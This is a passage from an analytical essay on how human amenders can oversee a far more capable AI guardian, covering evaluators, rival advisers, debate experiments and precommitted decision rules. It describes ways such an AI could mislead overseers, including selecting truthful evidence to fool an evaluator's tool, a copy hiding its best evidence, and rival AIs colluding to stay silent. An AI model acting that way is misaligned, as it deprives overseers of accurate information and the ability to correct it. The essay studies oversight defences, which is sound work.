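This works only if the amenders know how reliable the evaluator is, and secrecy makes that hard to find out. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes this point about evaluators in general. Cotra works at METR but thinks outsiders should not have to trust METR's judgment on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Publication also lets competing companies copy each other's safety methods. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable and that readers must still trust evaluators not to lie.

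Cotra wrote this in September 2026, and METR's November assessment fell well short of it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra notes that Anthropic had redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI was the main cause of the faster progress. Even Cotra, a colleague of the evaluators, had to take that conclusion on trust, having neither worked on the assessment nor seen the full version.

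### Access that the company can withdraw

Anthropic says it uses evaluators because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic would therefore show it to outsiders, who could publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The people amending the guardian's rules would need evaluators for much the same reason if the files described engineered pathogens.

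Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Сизов's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) describes the terms. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may comment publicly on the redactions, including whether it thinks they were justified.

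These terms are a clear improvement. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of the February review, but it didn't use that right or redact anything. For the November assessment, which METR had begun in August, Anthropic still had the right to redact any non-public information.

Working inside the company should also help evaluators find things they would not have known to ask for. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release come too late to catch some of the worst risks, which can arise while the company uses the model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. An evaluator who saw only the guardian's final report on a proposal would be in a similar position to someone testing a finished model.

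Critics doubt that better access is enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not one, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself if its staff had to be as independent of Anthropic as accountants must legally be of the companies they audit.

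Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the new terms, which deal with the veto but not with Anthropic's power to end the arrangement. The November assessment shows why that power matters. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. The prospect of losing access could affect an unpaid evaluator in the same way that the prospect of losing a client affected Gujarat's auditors. METR still published its criticisms.

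Someone with legal authority could compel access instead. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommends that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment. The amenders would already have such authority over the guardian. But a subpoena works best when its issuers know roughly what to ask for, and the amenders would still have trouble telling whether the guardian had handed over everything.

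Evaluators also make no difference if nobody acts on what they find. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examines this question using publicly available evidence of how companies responded to evaluations. This evidence can miss changes a company made quietly, and it can be hard to tell whether a company would have made a change anyway. METR's February review is one of the easier cases to trace, because METR identified a specific misstatement and then removed its objection in anticipation of a correction. However, correcting a sentence is a small concession for a company compared with delaying a model. The calculation of 0.50 + 0.45v assumes that the amenders always act on the evaluator's answer.

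### Evaluators that use AI tools

If a file runs to thousands of pages, human evaluators will want AI systems to help them read it. Evaluators already use AI on a small scale. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the November assessment, and METR used them mostly to analyse data. METR was therefore relying partly on a tool made by the company it was evaluating.

AI tools can share errors even when different companies make them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that language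 models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. An evaluator whose tools resembled the guardian could therefore have a low effective v even if those tools did well on ordinary tests.

The guardian could also exploit the evaluator's tool. In Li's study of slanted questions, the AI reviewer's verdict depended entirely on which check it ran, so a guardian that knew which check the evaluator would run could prepare a file that passed it. The guardian might also benefit from true assurances. For example, it could accurately report that three earlier reviews had found no error in its analysis, but if all three had used the same model with the same instructions, they would amount to little more than one review.

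Selecting evidence is easier still if the guardian has its own copy of the tool. Suppose it wants a safe proposal rejected, and each truthful selection of evidence has a 5% chance of making the tool rate the proposal as dangerous. If the chances are independent, a guardian that tries 60 selections has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then submit that one alone. The evaluator would see a single file containing only true statements, and a tool that is wrong on only 5% of files not selected this way. The evaluator could keep the tool's design and instructions secret, but a guardian far more capable than the tool might be able to predict its verdicts without a copy.

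## Rival advisers: when a second interested party brings out the truth

Besides using evaluators with no stake in the vote, the amenders could listen to a rival adviser, an informed party that wants the opposite outcome from the guardian. A rival has a reason to expose the guardian's misleading advice, just as a defence lawyer has a reason to expose a weak prosecution.

### How a rival changes the vote

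At p = 0.05, the guardian raises false alarms about 450 of every 1,000 proposals. A rival that wants adoption and knows everything the guardian knows can prove that those 450 are safe. The amenders then reject only the 50 dangerous proposals, and their average gain rises from 0.50 to 0.95, the most they could get with full information. The guardian cannot prevent this by changing its method, because the rival gains by separating the safe proposals from the dangerous ones in any group the amenders would reject.

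A second adviser that also wants rejection has no reason to correct the guardian, so the amenders can remain at 0.50. Full disclosure would also be stable, since neither adviser could undo what the other had revealed, but both would prefer the vaguer warnings. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) summarises Gentzkow and Kamenica's general result from 2017 that the effect of competition between senders depends on what information each can provide. If each adviser can always add whatever the others left out, competition does not leave the amenders less informed.

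Rivals can also make up for what the amenders don't know. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied parties who can withhold evidence but not fake it. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows what the parties want, since she can then draw the right conclusion when they withhold evidence. If she lacks that knowledge, competition is not generally enough, but it helps when two fully informed parties want opposite things, because each has reason to reveal the evidence the other hides.

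In the case where p = 0.30 and the guardian has conclusive evidence about 80% of proposals, sophisticated amenders gained 0.16 per proposal when the guardian hid proof of safety, and amenders who ignored its silence gained nothing. If a rival adviser has the same evidence and wants proposals adopted, both kinds of amenders gain 0.56 because they see every proof of danger or safety. If both advisers are silent, neither has proof, so the original estimate of 30% is correct. The amenders don't need to know how often the guardian has evidence, or even which adviser wants which outcome.

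### A rival that knows less than the guardian

These results hold only if the rival knows as much as the guardian. At p = 0.05, suppose the rival can prove safety for only half of the safe proposals. It says nothing when it finds proof of danger, because it wants adoption. A proposal is therefore more likely to be dangerous when the rival is silent, so the guardian can raise more false alarms. If the guardian warns about 900 safe proposals instead of 450, the rival clears 450 of them. That leaves 450 safe proposals and 50 dangerous ones under warning, the same as before, and the amenders gain nothing from the rival.

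The table compares such a rival with an independent evaluator that finds the truth equally often, reports it whichever side it supports, and says so when it finds nothing.

| How often the second adviser finds proof | Safe proposals the guardian warns about when facing a rival | Safe proposals the amenders still reject | Average gain with the rival | Average gain with the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
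| 25% | 600 | 450 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 900 | 450 | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| 80% | 950 | 190 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 950 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The rival does not help the amenders until it can prove safety in about 53% of safe cases. When p = 0.30 and the guardian wants adoption, a rival that wants rejection helps only if it can prove danger in at least about 74% of dangerous cases. A rival much less able than the guardian to prove its case could therefore win many individual arguments without improving the amenders' average result.

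### Why an advocate may search harder

An evaluator that reports everything it finds is better than a rival with the same success rate, but it may not search as hard. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) compares one neutral investigator with two opposed ones when the employer can tie pay only to the final decision.

In a simple version of their model, the amenders can tighten a rule, loosen it or leave it alone. Searching for evidence on either side costs an investigator 1 and succeeds 40% of the time. The amenders change the rule only if evidence turns up on exactly one side. A neutral investigator who finds evidence on both sides therefore produces the same decision, and earns the same, as one who never searched.

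To get this investigator to search both sides, the amenders must pay at least 12.5 whenever the rule changes. With any smaller payment, the investigator would do better to search one side or neither. The rule changes 48% of the time, so the amenders pay 6 on average for work that costs 2. If they use two advocates instead, they need to pay each one only 4.17 when the decision goes that advocate's way. This happens 24% of the time for each advocate, so the average total payment is 2. If the chance of success on each side were 50% or more, no payment tied to a rule change would get the neutral investigator to search both.

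The argument matters less for an AI investigator that can search with almost no effort. It could still apply if developers trained the AI on the decisions that followed its reports, since that training would reward one-sided searching in the same way.

### When nobody can check what the advisers claim

Suppose now that the advisers can prove nothing and the amenders are choosing a limit from a range of values. Both advisers know the right limit, and both want a stricter one. If the amenders asked them separately and adopted the less strict answer, neither could tighten the limit by exaggerating alone, so honest reports would be stable. But this protection is weak, because both would gain if both exaggerated.

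Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied a decision maker who hears from two experts in turn. They proved in 2001 that consulting both never helps if the experts are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. In the second case, letting the experts reply to each other can bring out the whole truth.

Having several questions to settle can also help, as Marco Battaglini showed in 2002. Suppose the amenders are setting two limits, one on pathogen research and one on computing power, and the guardian wants both stricter by the same amount. It has no reason to lie about the difference between the two limits, because changing the difference would move one limit closer to what it wants and the other away by the same amount. A rival that wants the pathogen limit looser and the computing limit stricter, again by equal amounts, has no reason to lie about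 their sum. The amenders can ask the guardian for the difference and the rival for the sum, and work out both limits exactly. They need to know the direction of each adviser's bias, but not its size.

Each adviser might instead know only about its own proposal. Teja and colleagues studied this case, which resembles two sellers competing for one buyer. Suppose two advisers each propose a replacement for a rule, each replacement has the same independent probability of being good, and adopting a bad one does as much harm as adopting a good one does good. Complete honesty is then each adviser's best reply to an honest competitor only if that probability is at least two-thirds. Below that, the competitor will often have nothing good to offer, and an adviser can win with a half-convincing case for a bad replacement. Teja and colleagues proved that the amenders can make honesty stable at any probability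 by committing in advance to how they will act on the reports, which includes sometimes choosing at random.

### Advisers who are each partly on the amenders' side

Real advisers may share some of the amenders' aims. Collina and colleagues studied several AI models, each with its own bias, advising one user. Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a when the truth is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be the payoff of adviser i. Their condition, market alignment, is that there are weights wᵢ ≥ 0 that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every a and y

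|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

Apart from the constant, the user's payoff must lie within ε of some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs (that is, within ε of their convex hull). No single adviser's payoff has to be close to the user's. For example, a doctor might consult several medical AI models, each backed by a drug company and inclined to recommend that company's drugs. If every relevant company takes part, the biases cancel in the average, leaving only the interest in good treatment.

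In the vote, suppose the guardian gets the amenders' payoff plus a bonus of 0.8 for rejection, which gives it a risk threshold of 0.02. A rival gets the amenders' payoff plus 0.8 for adoption, which gives it a threshold of 0.18. The average of the two advisers' payoffs is the amenders' payoff plus 0.4, which satisfies the condition exactly. Any pair of this kind satisfies the condition if one adviser is more cautious than the amenders and the other is less cautious, but not if both are more cautious. Advisers that care only about the vote don't satisfy it either, because no average of their payoffs depends on whether the proposal is safe. Vote-only advisers still revealed everything in the running example because each gained exactly what the other lost.

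The first of the paper's three main theorems applies when a perfectly aligned adviser could lead the user to her best action. In every equilibrium, she then gets at least what the aligned adviser would have given her, minus 2ε. In the proof, one adviser switches to the aligned adviser's method. The user then learns the best action and takes it, whichever adviser switched. No adviser gains by switching in equilibrium, so this outcome cannot raise the weighted average of their payoffs. Apart from the constant, that average is within ε of the user's payoff, so the switch could raise her payoff by at most 2ε.

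The second theorem requires an aligned adviser only to help the user estimate roughly how good each option is. But she must report her current estimates honestly throughout the conversation and choose each option with a probability proportional to e^(λμ), where μ is its estimated value. Small differences in what she learns then cause only small differences in what she does. Choosing this way lowers her expected payoff by at most the logarithm of the number of options divided by λ, or about 0.035 with two options and λ = 20, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1. The theorem also assumes, roughly, that the advisers' information is less useful to her the more she already knows.

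In the third, the user tests all the advisers, then relies only on the best one. She again gets at least the aligned adviser's result minus 2ε, with no assumption about how information is distributed. The advisers she rejects still care what she does, so one that dislikes the chosen adviser's influence has a reason to offer her something better.

Collina and colleagues tested how easily a group of models meets the condition. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, then judge them again under 100 reworded versions of the original instructions. The best weighted average of the 100 had a squared error about 52% lower than the best single version. For average human ratings of films, the reduction was 71%, though an unweighted average did worse than the best single version. These tests concern only whether the payoffs lie close enough together, and the condition is harder to meet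 if every model leans the same way. The researchers also computed equilibria for groups of up to six advisers. The user always did at least as well as the theory guarantees, and usually did significantly better with two advisers than with one.

Advisers must also respond to each other. In one of the paper's examples, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer each design their evidence as if the other did not exist. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reveals just enough to make her indifferent between convicting and acquitting half of the guilty defendants. Full information would give her 2, but her average payoff is 5/3, the same as if she convicted everyone without hearing any evidence. This happens even though the two lawyers' payoffs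 add up to hers.

The theorems assume that the user reasons perfectly, that the advisers commit to their methods and reach an equilibrium, and that all advisers have the same information. A follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), lets the advisers have different information. It guarantees users only what an aligned adviser could do with the information all the advisers share, so the guarantee doesn't cover anything that only the guardian knows. It also has several users, each making their own decision. If each adviser must treat all users alike, there can be equilibria in which no user learns anything useful, because an adviser may withhold information from everyone to prevent one user from acting on it.

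### A second opinion that the guardian can predict

Amenders might ask their own AI assistants about the guardian's recommendation. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who can predict what such an assistant will recommend, but not whether the listener will ask it. If she does, she takes both recommendations at face value and averages them, weighting each by how much she trusts its source.

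Suppose the guardian wants a limit of 0.62, the assistant will recommend 0.50, and the amenders trust the two equally and have no strong view of their own. If the amenders always consult the assistant, the guardian recommends 0.74, and they settle on the average, 0.62. If they consult it with probability c, the guardian's best recommendation exceeds 0.62 by c/(4 − 3c) times the 0.12 gap between the limit it wants and the assistant's recommendation. At c = 0.5 the guardian recommends 0.644, and the amenders choose 0.572 if they consult the assistant and 0.644 if they don't. The average squared difference between the limit they choose and the one the guardian wants is c(1 − c)/(4 − 3c) times the square of the gap, which is largest when they consult the assistant two-thirds of the time.

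Always consulting an assistant gives the amenders no protection if the guardian can predict the assistant's answer. Consulting it unpredictably helps a little, and so does using an assistant whose answers are hard to predict. Amenders who knew what the guardian was doing could discount its risk estimate, but they would need to know its bias, and they don't.

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an online forecasting game with 69 people. When participants saw advice from two AI sources, they gave weight to both and kept about a third of the weight on their first guess. A crude version of the offsetting strategy, which countered errors in the personal AI's advice, lowered the average error of the final forecasts. A guardian could use the same method to make people's forecasts less accurate instead. When consulting the personal AI took an extra step, some participants didn't try and others tried but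 failed.

### Experiments with AI debate

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by having two such systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Much of the evidence compares debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the relevant text. Kenton and colleagues found that same year that the benefits were smaller and less consistent when the judges could see everything the debaters saw.

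*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 68 people judged 121 factual claims about COVID-19. Half the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds with access to sources, and the judges could ask questions. The researchers analysed 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage over a single adviser was large for judges with mainstream views (71% against 56%) but not statistically significant for sceptics (69% against 64%).

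A common objection to such comparisons is that they make the single adviser argue for the wrong answer about half the time, which an ordinary AI system would not do. In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges were right about 84% of the time after an adviser argued for the correct answer and about 37% of the time after one argued for the wrong answer. If those rates held, a single adviser would need to be right about 70% of the time to match the 70.1% accuracy that judges reached with debate.

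Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them that the model was usually but not always right. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made no overall difference but improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

The objection is weaker when the adviser is a guardian with a preferred outcome. At p = 0.05, a guardian that always argued for rejection would be on the wrong side in 95% of cases, far more often than the advisers in these experiments. Debate seems to help most when the single adviser is misleading, which is when the amenders need help.

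*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoided the problem by letting every adviser argue for what it believed. One AI model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and defended it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the debates, a critic also chose whether to agree with the solution. The test covered 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles.

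The critic helped in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models. The judge's score, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, rose by 7 to 16 percentage points, mostly because judges accepted fewer incorrect solutions. The critic had no significant effect in the other two pairings. In those, it was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Further rounds of argument added nothing to the first critique. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation for the difference between pairings as a hypothesis because they tested only five, but it fits the calculation above, in which a poorly informed rival provides no benefit.

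*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) is the most recent of these studies. Its five experiments with human judges involved 507 people, about half of whom began with a false belief about the topic. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued assigned sides, and in the main comparison each person saw either one debate or one adviser. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, which also argued for an assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change.

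The improvement is limited. The debate group started almost ten points lower, and random guessing would have scored 50%. Combining several people's judgments after the debate, and giving more weight to confident ones, raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing, which suggests that amenders should record their votes before they confer.

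Debate affected AI judges' accuracy differently from model to model. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, and two other models improved significantly after the researchers had instructed them to hold particular beliefs. But the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though its drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Amenders who had an AI model judge the debate could therefore get a less accurate answer than if they asked that model directly.

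None of these judges faced a gap in ability nearly as large as the one between the amenders and a superhuman guardian. In 2025, Engels and colleagues studied the effect of such gaps, using chess-style ratings to measure how far one AI system outclassed another in four oversight games. Elasky and colleagues report that debate worked best of the four at any given gap, but that success declined in all of them as the supervised system grew stronger.

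### Could the amenders have a rival at all?

The guardian's rules may forbid the kind of rival that would help. Tegmark's Gatekeeper exists to prevent a second superintelligence, and any rule against AI systems as capable as the guardian would have the same effect. The amenders could propose an exception, but the guardian would advise them on that too, and it might have an unusually strong interest in the result. It would be easier to build two systems from the start, before either could influence the decision, or to have two countries bound by a treaty keep one each.

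Another option is to copy the guardian and have the copy argue the other side. The copy would start with the same abilities and, given the same files, could match the guardian's knowledge, which would solve the problem of the poorly informed rival. But it would also make the same mistakes. If both systems wrongly believed that 100 of the 950 safe proposals were dangerous, the copy would have no proof of safety to offer for those 100, and the amenders' average gain would be 0.85 instead of 0.95. The guardian would be reporting what it believed, so this loss would come from error rather than steering. However, agreement between the two advisers might make the amenders more confident in the mistake.

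Carro and colleagues saw something similar among AI judges. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone held the correct answer gave it up during discussion 26% of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong answer switched to the correct one only 18% of the time. In panels of seven different judges, the pattern reversed, and judges gave up the correct answer 11% of the time and the wrong one 28% of the time. The mixed panels also had more varied instructions, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from using different models.

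A copy of the guardian could also keep the guardian's preferences. If it secretly wanted rejection too, it could argue for adoption as instructed but leave out its best evidence. Amenders who expected a real rival to prove every safe proposal safe would take the omission as confirmation that the proposal is dangerous, and would be worse off than if they had known they had only one adviser.

Genuine rivals might still collude. Suppose the guardian cares ten times as much about one half of the proposals as about the other half, and the rival has the opposite priorities. They could agree that each will stay quiet about the proposals that matter most to the other. At p = 0.05, the guardian then blocks half of the proposals it cares most about, and the amenders adopt all the others by default. Both advisers do better than they would by exposing each other, and the amenders' average gain falls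 from 0.95 to 0.50, even if the amenders know about the agreement. Advisers that expect to face each other over thousands of proposals have many chances to make such trades and to punish a partner that breaks one.

Without a trustworthy rival, the amenders could question the guardian themselves and check its argument piece by piece. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a person can rely on such checks. In one of their examples, an AI model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule must meet 20 requirements and fails one, checking a requirement at random will reveal the failure one time in twenty, however persuasive the model is. After 59 independent random checks, the chance of having missed it is below 5%. But each extra check also gives a tired or careless person another chance to reject a true claim. The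 method requires a claim that a person can verify in parts, which may not be possible for a forecast of what would happen after lifting a ban.

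## Procedures the amenders can fix in advance

Someone who checks the guardian's claims at random has to decide beforehand how many checks are enough, but the amenders could settle much more in advance. The guardian gains influence by choosing its method when it already knows how the amenders will respond. The amenders could reverse that order by announcing how they will decide, or which tests they will accept, before the guardian begins its analysis.

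### A fixed standard of proof

At p = 0.05, the guardian can block half of all proposals because the amenders reject whenever a warning means a 10% chance of danger. Suppose they commit in advance to reject only when a warning means at least a 50% chance. Out of 1,000 proposals, the guardian can then add only 50 false alarms to its 50 correct warnings. The amenders reject those 100 proposals and adopt the other 900, all of them safe, so their average gain rises from 0.50 to 0.90. If they require a chance of at least s, their average gain is 1 − 0.05/s.

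| Standard for rejecting | Most the guardian can block | Amenders' average gain | Average result of adopting after a warning just short of the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 20% | 25% | 0.75 | −1 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.90 | −4 |
| 90% | 5.6% | 0.94 | −8 |

A high standard is hard to keep. If the guardian warns of a 30% chance of danger, the amenders' promise requires them to adopt the proposal anyway, for an average loss of 2, and breaking the promise has no immediate penalty. A guardian that expects them to break it at 30% will issue 30% warnings and block 16.7% of proposals. The amenders then gain 0.83 on average, so the promise is useful even if they would keep it only for warnings below 30%.

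The promise may be easier to keep when the guardian wants adoption. At p = 0.30, amenders who adopt only if the danger is at most 2% raise their average gain from 0 to 0.57. To keep the promise, they must reject some changes that are worth the risk, which is probably easier for a cautious council than adopting a change with a 30% chance of disaster.

The standard can also be too high for any evidence to meet. Suppose the guardian's best test catches all 50 dangerous proposals but also flags 117 safe ones, so that even its strongest warning indicates only a 30% chance of danger. Amenders who require a 50% chance before rejecting a proposal would adopt everything, including the 50 dangerous proposals, and gain 0.50. They would gain 0.83 if they rejected only the proposals the test flags.

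Bergemann, Gan and Li (2023), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, find the same weakness in a harsher rule that economists call "shoot the agent". The receiver demands the most informative reporting method and, if the sender uses any other, takes the action the sender likes least. This works perfectly if the receiver knows which methods the sender can use. If the receiver demands a method the sender cannot use, the sender is punished no matter what it does. *Information Bargaining* (2025) describes a milder threat, in which the receiver names the reporting method it will accept and otherwise ignores the sender.

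Bergemann, Gan and Li recommend a quota, in which the amenders fix in advance the share of proposals they will reject and use the guardian's evidence only to decide which ones. Suppose the guardian's payoff is the amenders' payoff plus a bonus for each rejection. Under a quota, the guardian's choice of method can't change its total bonus, so it does best by helping the amenders reject the right proposals. The amenders don't need to know the size of the bonus, or even whether it favours rejection or adoption.

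The amenders must choose the quota without knowing how good the guardian's evidence could be. Bergemann and colleagues choose the quota that minimises the largest possible shortfall from what the amenders could gain with the best available evidence. At p = 0.05, this criterion gives a quota of about 15% and a shortfall of at most 0.10. If the guardian can identify every dangerous proposal, the amenders gain 0.85 instead of 0.95. If it knows nothing, they reject 15% of proposals at random and gain 0.42 instead of 0.50. Amenders who judge each case on its merits risk a shortfall of 0.45, which is the whole value of full information.

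This protection depends on the guardian caring only about how many proposals fail, not which ones. If its bias could depend on whether a proposal is safe, the best quota is the one suited to the least informative evidence the guardian might offer. At p = 0.05, with no evidence guaranteed, that means adopting every proposal. For a single momentous vote, a quota amounts to adopting the proposal at random with a fixed probability.

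A guardian might also hide its better tests. *Screening for Choice Sets* (Gan and Li, 2026) describes an applicant whose project has a 30% chance of being good and a regulator who approves when that chance reaches 50%. A perfect test would lead to approval 30% of the time, and a test that is right 70% of the time would lead to approval 42% of the time, so the applicant conceals the perfect one. The regulator does best by promising the same approval rate for either test, provided that the approved cases meet a minimum standard, so that the applicant loses nothing by revealing the better test.

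### Choosing the tests

Amenders who know enough about a subject can specify the tests themselves, as drug regulators partly do. *Identification Design* (2025) cites US Food and Drug Administration guidance that companies should specify certain statistical adjustments before they see data comparing the treatment groups. The CONSORT guidelines for randomised trials cover how to report any departures from the planned analysis. Similar rules would stop a guardian from running forty simulations and reporting three, or from choosing a stress test because it is imprecise.

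The amenders can benefit from controlling only some of the tests. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Trials* (2021) studies investigations in which outside rules or the receiver fix some stages and the sender designs the rest. Suppose the amenders require a test that flags 90% of dangerous proposals and 20% of safe ones. At p = 0.05, it flags 235 of every 1,000 proposals. Each flagged proposal has a 19% chance of being dangerous, so the amenders reject all 235. Only five of the other 765 are dangerous, and the guardian can use them to block at most 50 proposals. This brings the total blocked to 285 instead of 500, and the amenders' average gain rises from 0.50 to about 0.72, entirely because of the test they required.

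The amenders may have time to check very little. Glazer and Rubinstein's *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004) studies a listener who can verify only one of two facts that a speaker knows. Suppose a proposal has two danger ratings, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The amenders want to reject it if the ratings total at least 1, the guardian always wants rejection, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If the amenders ignore the guardian and check one rating, they are wrong a quarter of the time. If they let the guardian pick which rating to check, and reject only when it proves to be at least 2/3, they are wrong a sixth of the time, which is the lowest error rate any rule can achieve.

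Some error is unavoidable when a proposal that deserves rejection matches each of two safe proposals on a different rating, because the guardian can describe all three in the same way. Either the amenders sometimes adopt the dangerous proposal, or their check sometimes lets the guardian block a safe one. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that the probabilities of error on the three proposals always add up to at least 1. With two facts, the best rule is still wrong at most a third of the time overall.

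Sometimes that rule requires a random check. Suppose there are three yes-or-no warning signs, all eight combinations are equally likely, and a proposal deserves rejection if at least two signs are present. The amenders can ask the guardian to name two signs, then check one of the two at random. They will then be wrong 3/16 of the time, compared with 1/4 under the best non-random rule. Glazer and Rubinstein also found that the listener has no reason to abandon the best rule after hearing the speaker, so the amenders would not be tempted to drop it, as they might be with a 50% standard.

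Real research takes time and money, and whoever pays for it can stop. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that gathers evidence bit by bit to win a regulator's approval. If research is free and delay does no harm, a company that decides when to stop gets every good drug approved along with too many bad ones, while a regulator who commits to a standard beforehand gets full information and makes no mistakes. If research is expensive, the company gives up too early, so the regulator should commit to a more lenient standard than she otherwise would. Henry and Ottaviani trace the FDA's move towards advance standards to the 1962 reforms that followed the thalidomide disaster.

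*Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan, 2022) lets the approval standard change as results arrive. The regulator's best rule keeps the standard fixed until the results are so poor that the company would quit, then lowers it just enough to keep the trials going. Longer trials therefore lead to more mistaken approvals. A regulator wouldn't need to lower the standard to keep a guardian with almost free computation running simulations, but it might need to for experiments in real laboratories.

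McClellan thinks a regulator could keep such commitments because it considers so many drugs, and breaking its word once would harm its later dealings. The same incentive would help amenders who vote on hundreds of proposals hold to a high standard of proof, but not a council that amends a treaty once in a generation.

The guardian may already have private information when it chooses an experiment. This usually helps the receiver, since the choice itself is informative, but Jiang (2024), in *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender*, found an exception. When favorable news takes far more resources to produce than unfavorable news, senders with different private information may all choose the same weak experiment. The receiver can then learn less than from a sender with no private information.

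### Releasing the raw evidence

The amenders could require the guardian to publish everything its tests produce, but the material may be too dangerous to publish or too long to read. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (2024) notes that reporting the results of every analysis avoids selective reporting but makes the findings much less clear.

A tally of simulation outcomes can sometimes give the amenders much of the information they need. In the earlier example with p = 0.05, three disasters that the guardian picked from forty simulations left the probability of danger at 14%. If a log shows that exactly three of the forty ended in disaster, the probability is 0.6%. The log contains nothing about how to make a pathogen, so anyone can read it. But the guardian must be unable to run unlogged simulations, which probably means that the amenders must control the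 computers.

The amenders could also withhold some data from the guardian and repeat its chosen analysis on that data. If a proposal is safe, each analysis might have a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. The guardian could try sixty analyses and submit one that raised an alarm, but that analysis would still have only a 5% chance of raising an alarm on the withheld data.

Zhang and colleagues give conditions under which their checking procedure reveals only whether a claim is true, a property cryptographers call zero knowledge. A guardian with secret files might use such a method to prove that they contain 37 safe simulations and three disasters without showing any of them. But it could not use the method to prove that the simulations resemble the real world.

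### Trying a proposal on a small scale

The amenders can try a change instead of predicting what it will do. In *We Test An Imagined Regulatory Future*, Sunstein (2022) recalls a company leader who said his firm could not do cost-benefit analysis and summed up what it did instead as "We test." In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani analyse how to combine research before an activity with learning after it has begun, when bad news can lead to its withdrawal.

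Suppose the amenders can try any proposal at one-hundredth of full scale. A dangerous proposal causes an accident in 80% of trials, and the amenders then drop it. The accident causes a loss of 0.09 instead of 9. At p = 0.05, 50 of every 1,000 proposals are dangerous. Of these, 40 fail the trial, leaving 960 proposals that pass. About 1% of those 960 are dangerous, so the guardian can block at most 100 of the 960. The amenders' average gain is about 0.86, compared with 0.50 without trials.

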